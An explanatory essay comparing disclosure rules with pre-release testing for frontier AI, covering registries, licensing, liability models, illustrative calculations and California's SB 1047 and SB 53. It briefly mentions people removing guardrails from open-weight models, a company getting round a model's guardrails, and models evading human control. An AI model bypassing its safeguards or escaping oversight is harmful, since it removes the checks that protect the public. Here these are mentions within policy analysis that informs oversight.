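# Regulating frontier AI: disclosure of models and training data compared with guardrails and testing before release

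## What each kind of rule requires of a developer

Frontier AI regulation is the existing and proposed law governing the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A government worried about what these models might do has two broad options. It can make developers disclose what they build and what they train it on, or it can make them test each model and limit its behaviour before release. Many laws do both, but the terms used to describe them are too vague to show this. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills cover matters as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems, yet the press calls all of them "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein propose asking of any bill which harm it addresses, how it intervenes, and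 which actor it targets in the chain from chip manufacturer to end user. Disclosure and testing rules for frontier models mostly target the developer, the company that trains the model.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition covers models that only might have such abilities, because a rule on testing has to apply before anyone knows what the model can do. The researchers conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Legislators usually rely on measurable criteria instead, such as the computing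 power used in training, the developer's revenue, or both.

### From training data to later updates

A developer first collects text, images and computer code, much of it from the open web. These data, the developer's code, its computing power (compute) and people's feedback on the model's draft answers are the training inputs. Rules on training data concern this first stage, though the developer may not have to comply until later. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers to publish a description of the data once a model reaches the public. General privacy law can apply sooner. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, scraped billions of images from sites such as Facebook, and Curl and Rozenshtein recount that a suit alleging violations of Illinois's biometric privacy law ended in a $50 million settlement.

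A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. The training software repeatedly adjusts a vast array of numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model or alter it through further training, so a developer who hands over the weights gives away much more than one who hands over a document about them. The developer then adds guardrails, which are limits on what the model will do. Some come from further training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the weights, by filtering questions and answers or monitoring how people use the system.

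A duty that begins at release does not cover internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model, sometimes long before its release and sometimes with no plan to release it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law-review study of the main American proposals, reports this gap as one argument for licensing a model's development as well as its release. The argument is that thieves can steal an unreleased model and a company can profit from one it never sells.

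Pre-deployment testing measures a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its guardrails. Testers may try the model with its guardrails removed to learn what it can do, and with them in place to learn how hard they are to bypass. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that outside experts examine the model too.

At release, the developer can either keep the model's weights on its own servers or publish them for anyone to download. If it keeps them, people use the model through a chatbot or an interface for other software, and the developer can still tighten the filters or cut off a user. Publishing the weights makes the model open-weight, though its training data may still be secret, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its guardrails. Most publication duties, registration proposals and licensing proposals take effect around the time of release.

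A model's abilities can change after its release. Developers correct faults and add features, while users connect the model to other software or find better ways of prompting it, and some of these changes raise its abilities considerably. A rule that applies only at release therefore covers a model that may soon behave differently. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers repeat the risk assessment when significant new information appears. A licensing agency has a harder problem, because it must decide how large an update has to be before the developer applies again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024, has begun to let makers describe some future changes in their original application, so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues doubt that this approach can easily be applied to general-purpose models, which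 have no single use against which to judge a change.

### Testing, acting on the result, and blocking a release

If a law requires only testing, a developer whose tests find that a model gives real help to someone making a weapon may still release it unchanged. A duty to act on the results makes release depend on what the tests find. Anderljung and colleagues propose standard protocols of this sort, under which a model could be released without restriction, released with extra safeguards, or not released. The developer still interprets its own results, however, and a regulator may learn of a bad decision only afterwards.

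Approval power is a government's legal power to stop or delay a release. For example, an American vaccine maker must submit its studies and draft label to the FDA, and it cannot sell the vaccine until the agency finishes its review. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something similar for AI in 2023, with an independent body that would license companies to deploy sophisticated general-purpose models.

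A company can also commit to acting on test results when no law requires it to. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, committed not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse. The weakness of such a promise is that the company can rewrite it.

Anderljung and colleagues divide frontier regulation into safety standards, visibility for regulators, and powers to enforce the standards, and they place disclosure under visibility. On this view, disclosure helps a regulator see which companies and models need attention, but it does not itself set a minimum level of safety. For example, a developer could comply with a law requiring it to publish its test scores even if those scores were bad.

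### What the developer discloses, and to whom

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to give information about a model, its inputs or its risks to the public, a regulator or vetted researchers. One of the lighter requirements is to disclose a safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Test results are more specific, because they concern one model and readers can compare them with another model's. A training-data summary describes the kinds and sources of data without including the data themselves. Access to the data would let an outsider search for a particular book or medical record, and access to the weights would let an outsider rerun the developer's tests and devise new ones.

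Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Published information reaches journalists, customers, rivals and people with bad intentions, which is a reason to include less detail. A developer can give a regulator trade secrets in confidence, but the public then has to trust the regulator to read them. Disclosure to vetted researchers falls somewhere between the two, with a regulator or developer granting them access on conditions such as secrecy.

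A rule can therefore be strict about what developers must disclose and weak about who must receive it, or the reverse. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes the registry in the table below. SB 53 is the California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans.

| Rule or practice | What the developer provides | Who receives it | The training data? | The weights? |
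|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework | Mainly the public | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Training-data summary | The public | No | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Watermarks and records of origin for AI-made content | The public | No | No |
| Proposed national model registry | Compute, model size, test results, and the amount, type and provenance of data | Government, in confidence | No | No |
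| Open-weight release, normally the developer's own choice | The weights | Anyone | Usually not | Yes |

All three Californian laws have "transparency" in their titles, but none requires a developer to hand over its data or weights, which is typical of laws with this name. The registry would collect much more information than the Californian laws do, but the public would see little or none of it. An open-weight release discloses the most to the most people, but a developer may still release a model's weights without revealing its training data.

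### Four instruments and the question of fit

Guha and colleagues compare four instruments that American lawmakers have proposed for AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They use "disclosure" only for information given to the public. Registration requires the developer to give information to the government, generally before marketing the system, and involves limited review. Licensing forbids an activity until the developer has met set criteria and received an agency's approval. Auditing requires someone to verify that a system complies with a regulation or standard, and need not happen before release.

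Guha and colleagues judge each kind of rule mainly by what they call vertical alignment, meaning whether compliance would reduce the harm that prompted the rule. Their leading example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. Such reports fed proposals to license or restrict large models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar guidance on Wikipedia, and argued that checks on the laboratories that make viral material might do more good than limits on language models. Their comparison is poor evidence about the risk today, because much stronger models have appeared since 2023. It is still fair to ask of any rule what the model adds to what a person could already find.

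A second difficulty is that a rule can serve one value while undermining another, which has been called horizontal misalignment. To check a system for racial bias, an auditor needs data on people's race, which privacy rules discourage anyone from collecting. When 25 US federal agencies had to assess the fairness of their own programmes, 21 cited data problems of this kind. Openness and control also conflict, because open models let more researchers find faults but also let more criminals exploit them.

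Disclosure looks less demanding by these standards. A regulator can demand information about a technology it does not yet understand, and legislators who disagree about whether a practice is harmful may still agree that people should know about it. But Guha and colleagues draw three conditions for success from research on older disclosure laws: readers must be able to understand the information, act on it and verify it. Company accounts in the United States come close to meeting these conditions, because analysts explain them and shareholders sue over false ones. Food labels do worse on verification. In 1994 Congress's audit office found that the accuracy of some 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. The federal government's inventory of its own AI systems was also incomplete. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and the border agency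 at first left out its face-scanning system.

They also think that performance figures help readers more than facts about training data. Meta trained a model called Galactica on selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science, so a buyer would have learned little from knowing the source of the data. That seems right for someone choosing a product, but it is less convincing for an author who wants to know whether a developer copied her books, since the model's accuracy is irrelevant to her question.

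Under the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose, a developer would register a frontier model before public deployment and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The registry would set no safety standards and grant no licences, and it would cover only models more capable than those already on the market in September 2024. They point out that drug makers, chemical suppliers and firms handling nuclear material already file much more. European chemical law, for example, requires registration of substances above one tonne a year, with safety and toxicity data. A developer that failed to register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its turnover, and other businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered. This requirement would give the registry some of the force of a licence, since an unregistered model would have few lawful customers, but the registry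 would not stop a dangerous model that was properly registered.

Registration has also failed in practice. In a sample of American clinical trials, almost 55 per cent broke the federal rules on reporting results, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone. For AI, Guha and colleagues add that it is hard to set a threshold for which models the rules cover. If the threshold is based on compute, better training methods will produce equally capable models that fall below it. Companies may also design products to stay under it, as the chip maker Nvidia did when the United States restricted exports of its fastest chips to China.

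Licensing has the same threshold problem, with more at stake in each decision. An agency would need criteria for judging a product that has no defined purpose. It would also need staff able to apply them, but fewer than one per cent of new AI PhD graduates in 2022 went into government. High compliance costs would also favour the largest companies, some of which have asked for licensing.

A third-party audit could spare the government some of this work if the auditor is independent. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but it had narrowed the audit's scope and required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the result. In randomised trials of pollution audits, auditors reported more truthfully when their pay did not come from the company they inspected. Guha and colleagues therefore favour paying auditors from a common pool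 and having a public body inspect them.

The four instruments overlap in practice. A duty to publish benchmark scores is also a duty to test, and a disclosure rule that only the richest firms can afford to obey works like a licence. Guha and colleagues therefore advise legislators to begin with the problem, which they see as companies learning of new risks before governments do. Their first recommendation is adverse-event reporting, in which developers and others tell a regulator about harm after it occurs, as drug companies already do. This requires a registry or something similar, because the regulator has to know whether different reports concern the same model.

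## The argument that fast technical change favours disclosure

Governments learn of new AI risks late partly because the technology changes faster than the law. Scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem, and it underlies a common argument for making disclosure the first step in regulating frontier models. The argument has three premises.

- Premise 1: A test or threshold fixed in law suits the models of its day and goes out of date as models change.
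- Premise 2: Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and rapid change widens the gap.
- Premise 3: Disclosure shows regulators and outsiders what developers are building and how they control it, which helps them decide what to regulate next.
- Conclusion: Governments should require disclosure now and leave most tests and limits until they know more.

The publisher Tim O'Reilly made this case in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), about six months after the release of ChatGPT. A month later, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a government register of models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. All these writers accept that other rules may have to follow, so their claim is about the order in which governments should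 act, and a reader could agree with it while still thinking that testing will matter more in the end.

### Thresholds and tests that go out of date

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the leading reasoning models of the time, using a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it is not quite comparable with the bill's threshold. Still, California would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

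Compute thresholds can also fail because developers can improve models without using more compute in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that such thresholds made sense when developers improved models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. More compute at that stage produced better models at a fairly predictable rate, so regulators could guess a model's abilities from the compute used. By early 2025, developers were also getting better results by letting models reason for longer when answering questions. The Act counts compute "used for training", which includes this later reasoning only under a very broad reading.

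Caputo suspected that progress from pretraining was stalling because developers were running short of good text. Other researchers disagreed, but the objection to compute thresholds applies either way. A threshold is a poor guide to a model's ability when much of that ability comes from compute that the law does not count.

Premise 1 is an argument against rigid statutes, but a testing law does not have to be rigid. Lawmakers can pass a general duty to test and let an agency set and revise the details. The American order required the Commerce Department to replace its initial thresholds, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep its criteria up to date. Winter and Bullock themselves recommend that an agency should define "frontier model". They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs, and duties to reduce risk by whatever method the developer chooses.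 This flexibility sacrifices some accountability, because an agency that can revise a rule quickly can also extend it to companies that the legislature meant to spare. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily, and legislators probably added the dollar threshold to assure start-ups that the bill would never reach them.

Disclosure laws need thresholds too. The 2023 registry proposal set its threshold slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and many models have since passed that level. An outdated threshold would burden developers less in a disclosure law than in a testing law, because the developer of an ordinary model would only have to fill in a form. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose replacing model thresholds with laws that cover large developers, whatever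 models they make. This would end disputes about whether an updated model counts as a new one, which the AI Act has already caused. The approach would work less well against a newcomer that trained a strong model cheaply.

Disclosures also go out of date. A description that a developer files in January may be wrong by March if the developer has retrained the model or connected it to new software. The twice-yearly checks in the later registry design by McKernon and colleagues would let an error last about six months. To keep disclosures current, O'Reilly would make developers report the measures they currently use to manage their own models. The reports would then improve as developers adopted better measures, without any need to amend the law.

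### What developers know, and what nobody knows

In 2023 O'Reilly complained mainly that regulators could not see how companies stress-tested their models, filtered the output or trained them to avoid bad behaviour. Published statements of AI principles did not help, because they promised to respect privacy without saying when a company would collect pictures of people's faces. O'Reilly warned that without operational detail, regulators and campaigners would "hallucinate" as language models do, filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible-sounding ideas that would not work.

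O'Reilly models his remedy on accounting. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to run their own businesses. Much later, standards bodies turned merchants' practices into detailed rules, regulators required public companies to report by them, and auditors began to check the reports. Similarly, O'Reilly wants AI developers to agree on a set of measures and report them regularly to regulators and the public. Regulators would then make the best practices compulsory as they emerged. He also supports a public ledger of incidents, and thinks the duty to report should cover much smaller companies than financial reporting does.

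The analogy with accounting also raises doubts about disclosure, however. Company accounts are useful because every company calculates profit in much the same way, and O'Reilly objects that existing AI disclosures make comparison almost impossible. Measures that each developer picks for its own purposes will not be comparable either, and a developer can drop one that has begun to look bad. A standards body could set a common list of measures, but the list could go out of date, as a fixed test does. A merchant also had a good reason to keep honest books for his own use, because mistakes cost him money, whereas a developer has less reason to measure harm to strangers. O'Reilly partly concedes this by citing the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who has pointed out that harms to society as a whole call for broader measurement than companies usually carry out.

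Another difficulty for premise 2 is that developers do not fully understand their models either. Hadfield and colleagues describe abilities that emerge when users interact with a model and that nobody can predict. Winter and Bullock agree that a model may have abilities its makers do not know about at first. Unlike a duty to disclose, which passes on what developers already know, a duty to test makes them find out more. Disclosure is the natural remedy if rapid change mainly widens the gap between what developers and regulators know. But if it leaves both of them ignorant, there is less to disclose, and faster change strengthens the case for testing.

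### Turning information into rules

Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry through which disclosure might lead to better rules. Developers of large models would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the models or the data files. The proposal deliberately kept this information confidential, whereas the draft EU law of the time would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues thought that officials who knew who was building what could better enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. Running the registry would also give the government staff who understood the technology. Legislators could later build on the registry if they wanted to require licences for some uses, such as managing the power grid.

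They also expected the registry to separate scrupulous developers from the rest. Most of those who registered would mean no harm, and a refusal to register would give the police a reason to look more closely. This works only if the government can discover unregistered models some other way. To address this, the proposal would make it illegal to use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask for proof of registration. That might catch a company with business customers, but not a group that trained a model for its own use.

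A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration, and nobody could then lawfully use its model. The government could therefore take a model off the market because of its developer's filings but, as in the later design, not because the model was dangerous.

Winter and Bullock argue for gathering information first because it keeps options open. Rules are hard to remove once passed, and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They contrast it with the government's hands-off treatment of the early internet, which they think has worked better over time. Two cases chosen with hindsight prove little about AI, but they are right that waiting makes sense if it will bring useful information and little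 harm will occur in the meantime. The International Center for Law & Economics uses similar reasoning to urge regulators to hold back, and recommends that future AI rules expire or come up for review at set intervals.

Winter and Bullock disagree with advocates of leaving the market alone, because a government learns nothing by waiting unless someone collects the information. They want developers to publish what is not sensitive and report the rest to a government office. The burden could be small. Under an American reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to email the government once every few months. Winter and Bullock would add audits after reporting, and they also want governments to test models themselves. Their position goes well beyond disclosure alone and partly resembles the "trust but verify" approach that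 California had already taken up in 2025.

Disclosed information is useful only if someone can act on it in time, and the argument for disclosure looks weakest on this point. Companies can pay specialists many times what governments offer, and governments are slow to gain new powers. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock accept this and make recruitment a central part of their plan, arguing that a competent agency takes years to build. In *Check Before Launch*, its case for mandatory testing, the think tank Third Way puts the budget of the American government's testing centre at $15 million and argues that this is too little to assess models systematically.

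Third Way recounts that in June 2026 another company found a way round the guardrails of Anthropic's model Fable 5 and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended the model worldwide, although it had made no systematic finding that Fable was riskier than its rivals. The problem was that the officials had no settled way of judging what they had heard, not speed, and a disclosure law would not have given them one.

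Some harms are also beyond repair by the time anyone learns of them. O'Reilly makes an exception for what Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calls a "one way door", meaning a decision that is very hard to reverse. O'Reilly's example is a small language model that runs on a laptop, since no regulator can recall it once people have copied it. He accepts that regulation may have to get ahead of the industry's own practices in such cases. He gives the exception only a short passage near the end of his essay, but it plausibly covers any release of weights. The same reasoning applies to a model that stays on the developer's servers but helps someone to start an epidemic, because outsiders might work out exactly what went wrong only after people had died.

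### Liability and incentives as an alternative

Other critics doubt that governments should rely on either instrument. According to Winter and Bullock, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants the government to enforce existing laws, help the industry set voluntary standards, and do little else. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues against government approval in particular and prefers lawsuits and the developers' own incentives. He wrote when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a review of new models before release, similar to drug approval.

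Lyons argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties and risks that researchers can measure, whereas a language model handles a nearly endless range of requests and even its makers cannot predict all its errors. An official certificate of safety, he says, would therefore give false comfort. He makes the usual objection that licensing favours large companies, and adds that it would push products towards a single pattern. He expects lawsuits to show, case by case, which abilities and design choices injure people, and says industry standards could grow out of the results. Lyons admits that this process is slower and messier than licensing. This is a difficulty for his argument if the problem is speed, because a court learns about a model only after the model has injured someone.

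His point about uncertainty is a good reason not to certify a model as safe, but a weaker reason not to test it. A test that finds only some dangerous models can still be useful, provided nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

The economist Roland Fryer points out that a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the company knows this and behaves strategically. He thinks uniform disclosure duties mostly generate paperwork, and would instead let developers choose between opening themselves to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, and keeping their secrets but accepting strict liability for the full cost of any harm. A company with something to hide would fear the audit and choose liability, so the regulator would learn something from the choice that it would not learn from a form. This depends on companies knowing how risky they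 are, which in AI they may not. It also depends on their being able to pay, because the threat of damages does little to deter a company if the harm would exceed everything it owns.

### An economic model of testing and liability

The limit on what a company can pay is central to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), which presents a mathematical model of a single developer and a population of identical households. The developer first chooses how far its algorithm will depart from existing ones. A more novel algorithm benefits users more, but its harm to everyone, including people who never use it, is more uncertain. The developer can then release the algorithm to everybody at once or first try it on a tiny group. Such a trial reveals the harm perfectly, and its only drawback is delay.

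Let *B* be the total benefit to users of a full release, and *h* the harm to each household. The developer is a monopolist and can charge users all of *B*. It also suffers *h* once, like each household, so it gains from releasing whenever *h* is less than *B*. Society consists of *N* households and the developer, so its total loss is (*N* + 1)*h*. Release is therefore good for society only if *h* is less than *B*/(*N* + 1), which is a far stricter condition when the population is large.

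The decision whether to test follows the same pattern, but depends on expected harm rather than known harm. The developer tests without any law when expected harm is very high, because it would suffer too. If expected harm is very low, testing is not worth the delay for anyone. In the wide range between, society would gain from a test but the developer skips it.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public because its own tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws. It gave access to a small group of companies so that they could improve their defences. Lyons takes this as evidence that developers will police themselves without a mandate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in the revised version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cite the same limited release as an example of the voluntary testing that their economic model predicts. But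 their model predicts such testing only when the expected harm is great enough to make the developer worry for itself. Anthropic's restraint over Mythos is therefore weak evidence that a company would hold back a moderately risky model.

Suppose that, in the 2023 model, a regulator controls both testing and release and makes every decision correctly. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the result still falls short of the best outcome, because the developer has already chosen how novel the algorithm will be. Even an approved algorithm does some harm, most of which falls on other people, and the expected harm rises with novelty. The developer ignores the harm to others and makes the algorithm too novel. Mandatory testing without approval or liability does worse, because the developer may still release the algorithm after learning how harmful it is.

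Full liability solves the problem within the model. If the developer must pay *Nh* in damages and also suffers *h* itself, it bears the whole social cost, so its choices about novelty, testing and release match society's. Real companies have limited funds, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider damages capped at the developer's revenue, which equals *B*. Capped liability still works after a test. If the harm to others exceeds the cap, a developer that released would lose all its revenue and suffer its own share of the harm, so it prefers to withdraw. If the harm is below the cap, it would pay in full. Capped liability fails before a test, because the developer knows it will never have to pay in full for the worst outcomes. It therefore gives them too little weight and may release without testing.

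Capped liability distorts a developer's decision about whether to test its algorithm, and a mandatory test removes that decision. Once the developer knows how harmful the algorithm is, even a limited threat of damages leads it to make the right decision about release. It also chooses the right degree of novelty, so no official has to approve anything. The remaining drawback is that products that did not need a test are delayed. Guerreiro and colleagues consider this drawback small, since a trial is usually short compared with the time people spend using a product.

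In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo suggests exempting small changes from testing, and compares needless tests to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill has changed colour. Such exemptions need care because, in the mathematical analysis, capped liability again gives a developer the wrong incentive when it can legally release without a test. It may choose a degree of novelty that is bad for society but still within the exemption.

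Testing before release can lead to more ambitious technology. In a numerical example from Guerreiro and colleagues, the unregulated developer picks a novelty of 0.6 and releases at once. A planner acting for society would choose only 0.16 if forced to release untested, but 10.7 if allowed to test first, because it could withdraw the algorithm if the trial went badly. The units have no real-world meaning, and Guerreiro and colleagues constructed the example to show that a planner who can test may choose more novelty than an unregulated developer.

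The three economists changed their recommendation in 2026. In their newer model, developers no longer choose how novel their systems are, and tests no longer reveal everything. The model also assumes that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. Liability now fails even without a cap, because an optimistic developer underestimates the damages it will have to pay. A tax on expected harm could correct for optimism if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend mandatory testing followed by government approval. The regulator limits the number of people in the trial, then uses the results to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal. Every developer in the model would like to release at least as widely as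 the regulator allows, so the same limit works for all of them and the regulator does not need to know their beliefs.

Much of this conclusion comes from the paper's assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so in any disagreement the developer is wrong by definition. If regulators misjudged the risk instead, the same power would block useful models. In the paper's framework, liability is likely to work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can trace harm to its source. Testing with approval is likely to work better when they disagree or when damages cannot cover the harm. Premise 2 of the speed argument, that developers know more, therefore favours liability if the other conditions for it hold. If a release cannot be reversed, the regulator should allow it only if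 the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm.

Neither version compares testing with a duty to disclose. Both also assume that someone can measure the harm, which the earlier paper admits would be hard.

### An illustrative calculation

This example compares disclosure with testing, using illustrative numbers. Suppose that releasing a model gains the developer 10, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is harmful and causes outsiders a loss of 200. A test costs 1, catches 80 per cent of harmful models and never raises a false alarm. Disclosure costs nothing and lets outsiders discover a harmful model and stop it after a share *s* of the loss has occurred, where *s* is 0 if they stop it at once and 1 if they are too late to prevent any of the loss.

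| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No release | | 0 |
| Release without rules | 10 − 0.1 × 200 | −10 |
| Test that catches 80%; developer withholds flagged models | 0.9 × 10 + 0.02 × (10 − 200) − 1 | 4.2 |
| The same test when it catches only 30% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.07 × (10 − 200) − 1 | −5.3 |
| Disclosure without a test | 10 − 0.1 × 200 × *s* | 10 − 20*s* |

In the testing rows, 90 per cent of models are harmless and each produces a gain of 10. The good test misses a fifth of the harmful models, or 2 per cent of all models, and each of these produces a net loss of 190. Disclosure beats this test only if *s* is below 0.29, which means outsiders would have to prevent more than 71 per cent of the loss.

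If the technology changes so much that the test catches only 30 per cent of harmful models, testing is still better than having no rules, but it is worse than releasing nothing, and worse than disclosure whenever *s* is below about 0.77. This supports the argument that fast change favours disclosure, but the argument leaves out that fast change may also raise *s*, because a more capable model can do its damage before anyone has read the disclosures. For a harm that nobody can undo, *s* is close to 1 and disclosure is worth about −10, the same as having no rules. An agency can prevent the fall to 30 per cent by keeping the test up to date, although real tests have faults even when they are new.

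A government can also require both. If *s* is 0.5, disclosure alone is worth 0 and the good test alone is worth 4.2, but together they are worth 6.2, because outsiders limit the damage from models that the test misses. With the outdated test, the combination is worth 1.7, which is more than either policy alone. Combining them loses its advantage only if outsiders act so quickly that the test's benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks.

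Liability can change whether a developer tests or releases a model, even without an order. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, releasing untested would be worth −10 to it and testing first would be worth 4.2, so it would test voluntarily. If the law caps its liability at 12, an untested release is worth 10 − 0.1 × 12, or 8.8. Testing first is worth only 7.96, because the test costs 1 and saves very little in damages, so the developer skips it. If the law requires the test and the model fails, the developer faces a certain bill of 12 against a gain of 10, so it withholds the model without being ordered to. With a cap below 10, it would release even a model that had failed, and only approval power could stop it. A duty to publish test results would not make the developer test, because if it skipped the test it would have no results to publish.

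## California's change from blocking unsafe models to publishing safety plans

California's legislature has passed bills taking both approaches. SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have required developers to test their most expensive models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their own test results, but lets them decide whether to release a model. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both deal mainly with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

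### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, and to expensive modifications of such models. Starting before training, a developer had to protect the weights against theft, be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

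Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also had to keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

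Under SB 1047, however, the developer would have judged the risk itself, with no new licensing agency to approve the model. It would have had up to 30 days after release to submit a signed statement about that risk. An attorney general who disagreed with the developer's judgement could have asked a court for an injunction or damages. The state could therefore have stopped a release only by persuading a judge, and it might well have learned of the problem too late to do so.

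Under the bill, a court deciding what "unreasonable" meant would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A developer with a much weaker plan than its rivals would have found it harder to defend itself in court if something went wrong. This mixture of compulsory testing and liability was fairly close to what Guerreiro and colleagues recommended in 2023.

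### The veto and the evidence dilemma

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a risky setting. He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for proactive guardrails based on evidence about how models were developing.

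His main objection applies to SB 53 as well. The new law keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model falls below both thresholds. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the legislature admitted that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law.

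After the veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma" that an international group of 96 experts had described. Legislators who act early, on little evidence, may write rules that are useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in models' abilities may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues add that early choices tend to last, as some technical decisions from the first years of the internet did even after the risks had become plain. Legislators therefore have reason to write the first rules carefully, but also not to leave them too late.

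Bommasani and colleagues recommend laws that produce evidence. Developers would publish more about their data, security, testing and effects on users, outside researchers would get legal protection when they test models, employees would be free to report dangers, and the state would collect reports of harm. They call the approach "trust but verify", meaning that the state relies on the companies' expertise and has others check their claims. They draw the need to verify from the history of other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed research on their products, and oil companies knew more about climate change than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that nobody should have to take a company's own risk assessment on trust, though they do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

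The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also argues that legislators need not wait for injuries before they act. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm, it reasons, and simulations and adversarial tests also count as evidence. Some of that evidence appeared while the report was being written. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

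The evidence dilemma is a good argument against rules that are hard to undo, but a weaker one for preferring disclosure to testing, since tests produce evidence too. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill and wanted outside evaluation as well as publication. SB 53 follows their advice on publication much more closely than their advice on evaluation.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

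The table sets SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, beside the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Those whose model took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions; an outsider must be able to check compliance | Public, with redactions; must cover ten topics |
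| Testing | Compulsory before release | Developer describes its own approach and summarises the results |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
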